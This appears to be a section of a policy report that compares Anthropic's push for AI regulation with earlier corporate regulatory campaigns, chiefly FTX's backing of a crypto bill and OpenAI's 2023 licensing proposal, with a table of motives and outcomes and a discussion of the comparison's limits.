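FTX was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange before it collapsed in November 2022. Earlier that year its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, campaigned for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. The bill would have put exchanges that sell Bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that mostly oversees futures contracts. The head of a crypto trade association told Fortune (2022) that Bankman-Fried and FTX were "the driving force" behind the bill.

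Supporters of decentralized finance, in which people trade through software without a company in the middle, fiercely opposed the bill. They argued that rules written around centralized exchanges such as FTX would shield those exchanges from competition by decentralized projects, according to The Block's *Bankman-Fried-backed bill to feature in Congress' first FTX hearing* (2022). Sacks has made much the same argument about Anthropic and startups.

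Consumer advocates mostly thought the bill was too friendly to the industry. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and two academics wrote to Congress that they were "deeply concerned", because the CFTC had no mandate to protect small investors and had brought only about 50 crypto cases since 2014. They also objected that the bill would let exchanges certify new coins themselves and would probably limit stricter state rules such as New York's. Self-certification and overriding state law were also among the main complaints about Anthropic's leaked draft.

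But this side was divided. The letter's signers accepted that the CFTC might be a suitable regulator if Congress amended the bill, and Phillips (2022), of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, told senators he was pleased to support the bill. After FTX failed, Senator Sherrod Brown said it leaned "too much to the industry" and that Congress should pause it.

Days after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that his past support for regulation had been "just PR", Forkast reported. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, later testified that he wanted regulators to crack down on FTX's rival Binance because he was sure it would increase FTX's market share, according to Blockworks' *5 hidden gems from Caroline Ellison’s FTX testimony you might’ve missed*. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

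The bill might still have been good for FTX's customers. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *The Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act* argued that the bill would have prohibited the misconduct that ruined them. It cited an FTX subsidiary that the CFTC already regulated. That subsidiary had to keep customers' assets separate from its own, and they were all accounted for after the collapse. The trade association's head replied that the bill would not have saved FTX International, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*. The committee's leaders had written the bill and much of the industry disliked it, so both had positions to defend. The committee's example is good evidence that such rules can work, but not that they would have applied to an exchange operating from the Bahamas.

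It is odd that Bankman-Fried campaigned for a law against the fraud he was committing. He may have expected the regulator to be lenient or to have no power over his offshore exchange, or he may not have thought about it much. A legislator who rejected the bill only because Bankman-Fried was dishonest would still have been rejecting a requirement that exchanges keep customers' money safe.

The collapse stopped the bill, but the Consumer Federation of America (2026) attacked a later one, the CLARITY Act, for again putting crypto under the CFTC. Senator Elizabeth Warren had said in 2022 that she objected to the earlier bill's content, not to Bankman-Fried's lobbying. The complaint continued after he went to prison, which suggests that other consumer advocates also objected to the content.

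### OpenAI's call for licences

OpenAI is the nearest comparison within the AI industry. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above some level of capability and be able to withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. He said he didn't want to burden smaller companies or open-source projects.

LeCun accused Altman, as well as Amodei and Hassabis, of fear-mongering. Other defenders of open models feared that licences would leave the field to a few large companies. From the other side, protesters outside Altman's talk in London that month demanded that OpenAI stop trying to build human-level AI.

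OpenAI's internal files on the proposal are not public, so this report relies on the company's later conduct as evidence. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, which would have treated general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. OpenAI later opposed California's two main AI safety bills. In May 2025 Altman told senators that a heavy-handed system of government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's position in AI.

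He may have changed his mind, or he may have found licensing easy to support while no bill existed. A licence for the most capable models may differ from the heavy-handed system he rejected in 2025, though licensing a model seems to require approving it. Congress never created the agency, so nobody knows whether licences would have protected the public or the companies that held them.

Anthropic also asked for strict rules in 2023 and backed away from them when California was about to vote, but it later supported SB 53 and proposed binding federal rules. LeCun made the same accusation against both companies in 2023, and it gave no indication that they would later differ in this way.

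### Motives and results

The table puts the four cases together.

| Company | Rule it sought | Critics who feared a favour to the company, or too much restriction | Critics who wanted stricter rules | Evidence of motive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | FDA regulation on limited terms | Rival tobacco companies | Some health advocates | Strong: internal documents about its reputation and lawsuits | A 2009 law stricter than its early terms |
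| DuPont | International limits on CFCs | European producers | Environmental groups and the EPA | Fairly strong: profit from substitutes, alongside growing evidence of harm | A treaty, then a complete phase-out |
| FTX | Oversight of crypto exchanges by the CFTC | Decentralized-finance advocates | Many consumer advocates | Fairly strong: its founder's own words and trial testimony | The bill stalled |
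| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models | Defenders of open models | Campaigners who wanted it to stop | Weak: mainly its later positions | No licensing law |

Both kinds of critic attacked companies that wanted a better reputation, a new market or trouble for a rival. The results didn't match the companies' motives either. DuPont stood to make a great deal of money and helped produce one of the most successful environmental treaties. Philip Morris's motives were probably worse, and the law it supported combined real gains with protections for the industry.

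The events after each company gave its support seem to have mattered more. Governments accepted DuPont's help, then shortened its timetable and taxed some of its gains. In the tobacco case, Congress required picture warnings that Philip Morris had opposed and created powers over advertising that the company had not requested, but kept the exemption for existing products. Both companies got less than they wanted because other people could rewrite the terms. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators, and the states could not have filled the gap.

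DuPont's critics also had a big advantage over Anthropic's. Scientists outside the company could measure ozone over Antarctica, so governments didn't have to rely on DuPont's word about the danger or how fast to act. Much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. Outside evaluators with enough access could provide more independent evidence, which is one reason the dispute over who appoints them matters.

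### How far the comparison reaches

Three of these four companies were plainly acting at least partly in their own interest when they asked for regulation, but four hand-picked cases can't show how common that is. Even in a random sample of four, this result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The cases also can't show how often such companies are attacked from both sides, because the attacks were part of the reason for choosing these cases.

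This selection of cases probably also makes companies look worse than they are. Philip Morris's files became public because states sued the industry, and Ellison testified because prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. A company that sincerely supported a good rule and broke no laws would rarely have to release its records, so the best-documented cases tend to be those that reflect badly on the company.

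Anthropic's incentives also differ from those of the older companies. Philip Morris was defending a product its customers already knew was deadly, and DuPont was leaving a low-margin business. Anthropic asked for rules on the models it sells while its sales were growing twelvefold in a year. A slowdown could cost Anthropic much more than the end of CFCs cost DuPont, though it might cost little if all its competitors had to slow down too.

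Anthropic's internal records on lobbying remain closed. The Pentagon lawsuit made public emails about military uses of Claude, but not the discussions that led to a clause letting evaluators certify themselves. In 2000, an outsider could have read everything Philip Morris had published about regulation without learning that its lobbyist had threatened to kill a bill over the states' power to require warnings. Anthropic's records might be just as damaging, or they might show that its policy staff argued for stricter terms than Congress would accept.
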